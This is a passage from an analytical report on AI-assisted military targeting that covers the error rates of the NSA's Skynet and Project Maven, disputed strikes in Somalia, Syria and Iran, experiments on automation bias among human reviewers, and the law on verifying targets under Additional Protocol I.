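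A better algorithm reduced the false-positive rate to 0.18%, at a setting that missed half of the known couriers. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This cut the rate to 0.008%. The extra data made the results slightly worse on a different measure, based on how close to the top the known couriers ranked.

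Both rates are low, but they produce thousands of false positives in a population of 55 million. Popular Science's *Can the NSA's Machines Recognize a Terrorist?* calculates that a rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000. A rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. The precision of the resulting list depends on the actual number of couriers, which the slides do not include. The table uses three invented totals and assumes that half of the couriers are found in each case.

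| Courier phones among 55 million | Couriers found | Precision at a 0.18% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.008% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

For 90% of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, even at the lower false-positive rate, Pakistan would have had to contain about 79,000 courier phones. A program that correctly classifies more than 99.9% of ordinary people can therefore still produce a list made up mostly of ordinary people.

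The rates are also uncertain. A false-positive rate of 0.008% is eight phones out of 100,000, which has a 95% interval of about 0.004% to 0.016%. Across the whole network, that means 2,200 to 8,700 false positives. The share of couriers found is far less certain because it is based on seven phones. If the software found four of them, the interval would be 25% to 84%, and wider if one man had used two of the phones. It is also unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 test phones were the ones used to train the software. If they were, the reported false-positive rate is probably too low.

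When the analysts ran the software on all 55 million phones, they had no list of true couriers to compare the results with. Instead they counted how many of the top 500 phones were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen them for surveillance. With the extra training data, 21 were tasked, far more than the 0.64 or so expected by chance. But this 4.2% share doesn't measure precision, because an untasked phone could belong to an undiscovered courier and a tasked one to somebody else. To estimate precision, the analysts would have had to draw a random sample from the 500 and find out who was using each phone in it.

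The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants could easily have the same travel pattern as a courier. The slide also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied, so a reviewer who relied on the agency's own files would have counted him as a correct identification.

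People disagree about whether Skynet led to any killings. Best Practice AI's *The US National Security Agency achieves false positive rate of 0.008%* quotes an Ars Technica report, which recalled a former head of both the CIA and the NSA saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata" and suggested that many of those people may have been innocent. But the remark was not specifically about Skynet, and the slides describe preliminary research and mention no strikes. An agency might also prefer to follow a courier rather than kill him. The error rates show what would have gone wrong if someone had used the scores alone, but they do not establish that anyone did.

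### Maven in Somalia

Results from actual strikes would be more informative than any test if outsiders knew which strikes had used AI. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. The last row of the table shows deaths per strike.

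| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

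The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. If the risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed in the same period. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The looser rules also covered the last months of the "before" period, so the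 comparison does not separate the old rules from the new ones.

Troops did not always use Maven once it arrived. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it, according to Kraus. Manson told Hendrix that the program then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and persuade them to try it again. Their opinion improved when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. Maven therefore probably played no part in some strikes in the "after" period. The number it did assist is classified.

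Even the number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. A check based on the official count would have almost no casualties to compare.

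Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers claims that the technology has already proved itself, but the same figures do not show that it made targeting worse. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and establish who each strike killed. As with Lavender, a count of civilian deaths alone would not give the system's error rate.

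Supporters of the software can point out that mistakes also happen without it. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed that better AI on military drones would have saved them, though nobody can test that claim now.

### A correct detection near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

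The image recognition correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is about who was in it. A test of Maven's accuracy with vehicles would have counted this case as a success whether the men were fighters or labourers, so a high score would not have helped the commander determine which they were.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12.

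Amnesty International examined satellite images of the site and found that the school building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target record from before the wall was built could have listed the building as part of the base, so outdated information is a plausible explanation for the strike. But the images cannot show what was in the planners' file or when anyone last updated it.

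They also cannot show whether AI was involved. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in those same 24 hours, so Maven may have processed this target, but the timing is not evidence that it did. Either an analyst working by hand or a program would have made the same mistake by taking the building from the same old list.

Old records are a different problem from poor image recognition. Software that labelled the school a "building" would have been correct. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes blue outlines on Maven's map that mark schools, hospitals and other places US forces must not strike. These outlines can protect a school only if someone has recorded that the building is a school.

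Errors like this build up even if nobody changes the software. Suppose every entry on a target list is correct when written, but 2% of the buildings change use each year. After ten years, about 18% of the list would be wrong if nobody revised it.

Reviewers who checked nominations only against the old files would find no errors, whether they examined a sample or every target. To find the mistake, they would need a recent image, a local source or even a current map.

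## How a stated accuracy rate affects people who check single cases

A force unwilling to approve targets on a sample result alone could still verify each target and tell its reviewers the result. Each reviewer would then start a file knowing that about nine in ten names on the list are right. Knowing this can change the reviewer's decision, even if they read the file as carefully as before.

Suppose a man's file contains evidence, such as regular shifts at a bakery, that is three times as common among civilians as among members of the armed group. A reviewer who starts from even odds that he is a member would end at a 25% chance. A reviewer who starts from odds of nine to one would end at 75%, because the evidence only cuts those odds to three to one. If the rule is to approve as a target anyone who is more likely than not a member, the first reviewer rejects the man and the second approves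 him.

The second reviewer has reasoned correctly if the 90% still holds for this list. If a lower threshold has cut precision to 66%, the chance that the man is a member is about 39%, and the reviewer has approved someone who is probably a civilian. The correct decision also depends on the approval rule. If reviewers could approve only men with at least a 90% chance of being members, the 90% rate alone would just meet the standard, and any evidence that a man was not a member would be enough to reject him as a target.

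### Experiments on stated accuracy

Few people calculate odds like this, so researchers have tested what they do instead. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach had 1,994 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

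Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Stated rates of 60% and 70% made little difference compared with no stated rate. The effect was modest, with the stated rate explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer did not change the results.

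Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model in the first half of the test, so following it more often was usually sensible. But someone whose job is to catch a system's errors adds nothing by deferring to it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a system that is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time, while one who overrules it in ten cases out of 100 could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, depending on which ten. The number of rejections is therefore poor evidence that a review works.

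Other experiments had mixed results on whether a stated rate matters. In a test of how well people spot deceptive writing, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any accuracy figure raised trust in the machine, even a claimed 50%, which is no better than chance. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) had 281 people decide on loan applications with a system's advice. Telling them the system was 75% accurate did not change how often they followed its advice.

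The loan result fits the speed-dating result, where stated rates of 70% and below also had little effect. If a force announced a 90% result, that figure would be in the range where Yin and colleagues found that people follow a model more readily.

### Military identification tasks

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the rejection of good machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Describing an algorithm as extensively tested raised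 the share of answers changed by about 1.7 percentage points. The average share across all advisers was 23%.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide.

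| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but no better at accepting good advice. Their training may explain the first result, but the study cannot prove it, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, but the difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

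The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. It would be if the description predicted how often the advice was right, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. An analyst trained to respect test results could be misled in the same way by an accuracy rate that no longer applies.

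People can defer heavily to a machine even when they are given no accuracy rate for it. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants in a simulated drone operation saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had been. A robot that had said it could be wrong gave its opinion, which was random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy across all those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed their answers in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

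### When the evidence is not on the screen

Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked image again, so they could check the robot's assessment only against a doubtful memory. Those who changed their answers to match the robot's had been less sure of their first answers than those who kept theirs. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder aircraft rounds, in which one identifying feature was hidden, because nobody could verify the advice by looking.

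Reviewers cannot make up for missing evidence by paying closer attention. Suppose a reviewer sees only a name and the word "militant" for each of 100 nominations, 90 of which are correct. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the ten wrong names, so a suspicious reviewer who rejects 20 names will, on average, remove 18 correct ones and two wrong ones. Of the 80 left, 72 are correct, so precision is still 90%, the same as for a trusting reviewer who rejects nobody.

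A little more evidence helps only with the errors it can reveal. In the 20-second check that one Israeli officer described, a voice could reveal that a person on the list was a woman, but not that a man on it was a civilian. Even experts with full access to the evidence catch some kinds of error far more often than others. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how often a second reader corrected the software when it wrongly flagged harmless findings as suspicious. The readers corrected 63% of the errors on large calcium deposits, 46% on small ones and only 21% on benign masses. Overall, they corrected 119 of 265 errors, or 45%.

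### Errors that reviewers seldom meet

Another difficulty for a reviewer of a good system is that most files contain no error. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible.

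People may miss rare targets for several reasons. Those who keep answering "no" can fall into the habit and stop searching too soon. They may also demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. In their 60-person study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention.

Comparing a face with an identity photo is closer to target review, because the checker must decide whether a claim about a person is true. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. On a list with 3,700 wrong names, reviewers would miss about 925 at the lower rate and nearly 1,850 at the higher one. Even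 the weaker review would remove about half of the errors.

These figures warrant caution. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes two other face-matching studies in which rarity made no significant difference. Reading an intelligence file for two hours also differs from scanning an image for a few seconds. The experiments varied how often errors occurred, so they do not establish that merely telling someone errors are rare has the same effect. A reviewer who never heard the rate would still encounter a wrong name only once in ten files, and might become less watchful anyway.

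If the effect carries over, improving a system would make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people wrongly followed automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Distrust of good systems

Many people also reject advice they should take. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the system was right in seven cases out of ten, while participants were right in about half. Their mistakes were split almost evenly between following bad advice and ignoring good advice. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill.

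Soldiers may be especially wary of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But Holbrook's participants usually deferred to the machine when they disagreed with it, and people may not notice or admit how much a machine has influenced them.

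Distrusting a system when it is correct can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. They attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, together with a habit of relying on the automatic settings.

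Reviewers who distrust nominations too much usually err by rejecting a genuine militant, while those who trust them too much err by approving an attack on a civilian. A force that considers the second mistake much worse should accept a good deal of distrust in return for fewer wrong approvals. It should not assume that making reviewers more suspicious in general will achieve this, since they may reject more nominations of militants and civilians alike.

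### Remedies tested on reviewers

Feedback is the best-supported way to correct a misleading rate. Halfway through each speed-dating experiment, Yin and colleagues showed participants how often the model had been right so far. When it had been right 80% of the time, the stated rate mattered much less afterwards. When it had been right only 55% of the time, participants who had read a stated rate of 60% no longer differed from those who had read 90%, although a later experiment still found some difference between those who had read 50% and those who had read 90%.

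This feedback covered only 20 cases, and results from so few cases can mislead. A system with 90% precision has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 20 nominations and a 13% chance of making four or more. Feedback also requires knowing whether each nomination was correct, which a reviewer of wartime targets may never learn.

An army could give reviewers some feedback by planting files of known civilians among the real nominations and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect in seven ways, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. If 10% of real nominations were wrong, making errors as common as correct nominations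 would take 80 planted files for every 100 real ones, which would nearly double the work.

Explaining the system's reasoning can lead people to accept its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, and 48.8% after also seeing explanations.

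A confidence score for each case is more useful in principle than one rate for the whole list, because it can direct attention to doubtful names. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, the pathologist and the software both got the diagnosis wrong in 19 reviews, all of them on six cases to which the software had given low confidence scores. Pathologists working unaided had diagnosed four of those cases correctly. Sending low-confidence cases to someone who had not seen the software's answer might have caught some of these errors. He and colleagues report mixed results from earlier studies, in which people followed confident predictions more often but did not become more accurate. A score is no help when a system gives high confidence to a wrong answer, as the Air Force's missile detector did.

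Reviewers could instead write down their own verdict before seeing the system's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a required period of thought before the advice appears, and note that similar measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In target review, analysts would receive the underlying evidence without the score or the list's accuracy rate. A commander could consider the rate afterwards. Reviewing this way would take longer than confirming an answer and would not help if the evidence itself were wrong.

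The evidence for training is less direct. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants, the estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore increase reliance, but the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not test a course. Choosing reviewers carefully may matter as much as training them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found that officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos and were no more accurate than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to training or years of experience.

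### From the laboratory to a war

No lives were at stake in these identification experiments, and Yin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for life-or-death decisions. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants were more reluctant to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian, which suggests they took the task seriously, but Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

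Analysts facing real stakes could check files more or less carefully than paid volunteers in a laboratory. An analyst who knows that a family will die if the file is wrong may read it more closely. The same analyst may also be exhausted or grieving, or have a superior demanding more targets, and may review files for months. Laboratory sessions lasting minutes cannot show how these pressures combine.

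The experiments also left participants free to disagree. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the errors result from the organisation's decision, not an individual's bias. Training analysts to question a machine would do little good if they were ordered to accept its answer.

A military could test the effect of a stated rate by giving analysts old files whose answers it has since established, and telling only half of the analysts the system's accuracy. It would compare how many wrong nominations each group approved and how many right ones each rejected. Each group would need to judge about 60 wrong nominations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share that analysts approve. If one file in ten contained a wrong nomination, each group would need to judge 600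 files, which would take 1,200 hours at two hours each.

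## What the law requires before each attack

International humanitarian law requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to verify their targets, so an army whose reviewers defer to a machine has a training problem and may also have a legal one. The main text on this duty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

### The rules on verification and doubt

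Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a war to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection.

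The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so the duty concerns the person or object that the attacker is about to strike. The article does not mention lists of targets or the methods that produce them.

A target's status can also change after someone has checked it. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A house where fighters stored rockets last month may have no military use today. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

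Two other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Both must still verify targets under customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists verification as Rule 16 of customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification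 with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers it likely that the rule applies both to wars between states and to wars involving armed groups. In the latter, it binds the armed group too.

The customary status of the rules on doubt is less settled. According to Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law, but the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual did not accept the two articles on doubt as customary. That edition still prohibited attacks on civilians or civilian objects based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status. The July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

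Israel does not claim to be exempt from customary law. Its Supreme Court applies that law to the army, and the IDF says that its use of Lavender complies with international law.

### What "feasible" means

The law requires attackers to make every feasible check, which is less than every possible check. Schmitt and Schauss trace how the wording changed. The ICRC's 1956 draft rules called for "all possible precautions". At a 1972 conference, several government experts objected that absolute duties would be unworkable for armies. The Protocol's negotiators then chose "feasible" over "reasonable", which some of them found too subjective.

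A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and France adopted this definition when they ratified Additional Protocol I. According to a Dutch military manual, the precautions a commander must take depend on the choice of weapons and tactics, the intelligence available and the time available. A platoon under fire can feasibly check much less than a headquarters that chooses when to bomb a house.

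Some authors have argued that a precaution is not feasible if it adds any risk to the attacker's own troops. Schmitt and Schauss call this position extreme. They think the added risk counts against a precaution but does not automatically rule it out.

Lawyers also differ on how to weigh a precaution's military disadvantage against its benefit to civilians. For Wolf, a precaution is feasible if the benefit outweighs the disadvantage. For Schmitt and Schauss, it is feasible unless the disadvantage is excessive compared with the risk to civilians. If the military disadvantage of delaying an attack to check a target were slightly greater than the benefit to civilians, the army could skip the check under Wolf's test but not under Schmitt and Schauss's.

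Under either test, the answer depends on how often the system is wrong. Wolf compares a system that gets two in ten nominations wrong with one that gets one in 100 wrong. If a slower procedure halved either system's errors, then on a list of 1,000 names it would prevent 100 wrong nominations by the first system and five by the second. The law could require that delay for the first system but not for the second. An army therefore needs to estimate the system's error rate to determine which further checks the law requires, and Wolf counts making that estimate as a possible precaution in itself. A sample-based accuracy check is one way to estimate the rate.

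Cost is relevant only to how much checking an army must do. As Wolf points out, no state could argue that the ban on intentionally attacking civilian objects is too expensive to obey.

Courts ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have decided to attack. This standard protects a commander who checked properly and was still wrong, but gives less protection to one who made little effort to check. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them.

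### The class and the person

An army can decide for a group as a whole that it may lawfully attack the members. US forces do this when they declare a group hostile, and troops may then attack anyone they positively identify as a member. Wolf calls this decision "legal qualification" and separates it from the later work of identifying and locating each member. The table lists his stages, with an example of a mistake at each.

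| Stage | Question | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class of people may the army attack? | The army includes civil defence workers |
| Choice of method | Will soldiers, analysts or software decide who belongs to the class? | The army picks a fast method that makes more errors than a slower one |
| Choice of features | What evidence will count as a sign of membership? | Many civilians share the feature |
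| Classification | Does this person belong to the class? | A reviewer approves a wrong nomination |
| Identification and location | Is the person at this address the one on the list? | A relative is carrying the target's phone |

The first stage is seriously disputed. The United States holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and Schmitt and Schauss agree. The ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. An army could attack the group's bookkeeper at any time under the US view, but only while he was taking a direct part in the fighting under the ICRC's. The Protocol also specifically protects civilian civil defence workers. If an army classed them all as fighters, software that recognised them perfectly would still produce a list of unlawful targets.

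Even when attackers correctly decide that a class of targets is military, they can still be wrong about whether a particular target belongs to it. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian. In his example, staff carefully study a factory and rightly class it as military. To protect the pilots, their commander orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot distinguish it from similar civilian factories, and they hit the wrong one. If the duty ended with the study of the factory, this carelessness would be lawful. A real case of misidentification occurred in 1999, when attackers bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

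A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform usually needs only to classify him, not know his name. Software that scores people from their records first proposes a name, and someone must later establish that the man in a particular house is the man with that name. Wolf notes that existing targeting procedures do not separate these two steps, probably because they are based on the assumption that troops make the decision when they encounter the target.

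### Proxies and thresholds

A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and even his uniform is only indirect evidence that he does. Wolf calls such signs proxy features. Frequent changes of phone are also a proxy, but a much weaker one. The law does not forbid an army from combining several weak proxies, as long as together they are linked closely enough to what makes a person a lawful target.

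In one of his examples, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxy features has a 90% chance of belonging to the class. With nine features the chance might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. The army has to decide how many features are enough.

Wolf also shows why a strict answer is unattractive to a military. Suppose 99% of the people who show every feature are members, but only half of the members show every feature. In a group with 5,000 members, a system that required a full match would find 2,500 of them, miss the other 2,500, and wrongly nominate about 25 people outside the group. Accepting anyone with 90% of the features would find more members but also nominate more civilians.

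Wolf treats the choice of threshold as a precaution, so a commander must weigh the extra members found against the extra civilians put at risk. He does not name a percentage that would make a threshold lawful, but he says that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if a very large share of nominations is wrong and reviewers do not correct the errors. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, however much military advantage is lost by avoiding them.

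A reviewer is another safeguard, and can either look at some of the system's data and judge whether the nomination seems right or apply evidence that the system has not used. The reported check that Lavender's targets were men is an example of the second approach. According to Wolf, whether a reviewer must go further depends on how many errors remain after the existing checks and how much time another check would take.

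He sees no intrinsic reason why software must make more errors than human analysts. If a system made fewer, choosing it could itself be a precaution, though the army would still have to take feasible precautions at the other stages.

### Why the law sets no percentage

The diplomats who drafted the Protocol considered proposals to define doubt more precisely. Australia proposed presuming a person to be a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain proposed keeping the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the conference rejected both proposals and left the required level of certainty open.

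They argue that the articles cannot forbid an attack whenever any doubt exists, because states have never behaved that way. Speculation, at the other extreme, is never enough. States and experts have described the ground in between in different ways:

- Britain's manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.
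- ICRC guidance from 2009 asks for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.
- A manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts, asks whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

Armed forces sometimes adopt policies that are stricter than the law. In 2013 the United States required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The Trump administration loosened this policy in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived there, which did not change what the law of war required.

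Scholars have tried to make the legal standard more exact. Geoffrey Corn borrows a scale from US law on police searches. He would accept "reasonable suspicion" for enemy troops and equipment in a conventional battle but require a "preponderance" of the evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. Adil Haque would require at least a reasonable belief, supported by decisive evidence, that a person is a lawful target, and near certainty for a member of an armed group who does only minor administrative work.

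Schmitt and Schauss instead compare the value of the attack with the harm of a mistake. They would allow an attack on a possible target if:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

Both probabilities depend on p, the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to kill the person whoever he is, and that killing a real target would certainly achieve the desired effect. The condition then becomes:

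p ÷ (1 − p) > harm ÷ value

If a commander thought that killing a civilian by mistake would do twice as much harm as killing an insurgent leader would do good, p would have to exceed 67%. For a junior fighter, the harm might be 20 times the good, and p would have to exceed 95%. A p of 90% would be enough to attack the leader but not the junior fighter.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put real numbers on its values. But it illustrates a principle they share with Haque, that a less important target requires more certainty. Officers using Lavender reportedly did the opposite, checking junior militants the least.

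One objection to the formula is that it borrows its reasoning from the rule of proportionality, which permits some incidental harm to civilians near a lawful target. A civilian whom an army has mistaken for a leader is the object of the attack, and the Protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack at all. The importance of the man he resembles does not seem to justify giving him less protection. Schmitt and Schauss can answer that any workable standard accepts some risk of mistakes, so something has to determine how much. They describe their proposal as tentative.

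The duty to verify a target does not end when the attacker reaches the required level of certainty, whatever that level is. Schmitt and Schauss write that an attacker who is sure enough to treat a target as lawful must still use any feasible means to resolve the remaining doubt, unless that doubt is mere speculation. On this reading, if a staff is 95% sure of its target and a drone could take another look within ten minutes without letting the target escape, the staff has to send the drone.

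### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

The committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign, in which aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed roughly 500 civilians. The committee was deciding whether to recommend criminal investigations, which would require evidence of intent or recklessness. An attack could therefore break the rule on verifying targets without meeting the committee's test for an investigation.

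Some of NATO's target categories were broad, such as government ministries and "military-industrial infrastructure". The committee wrote that "a general label is insufficient". Each component that NATO attacked had to make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it had to offer a definite advantage at the time. The committee applied this test to the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, where a NATO strike killed between 10 and 17 people. The building was a lawful target if NATO attacked it as part of the military communications network, but the legal basis was more debatable if NATO attacked it only for broadcasting propaganda.

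In another strike, a bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train, and the crew then launched a second bomb that also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee studied cockpit footage frame by frame to establish where the crew had been aiming and when the train came into view. It found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had at most seven or eight seconds to react to the train before the first bomb hit. Its members disagreed about whether launching the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

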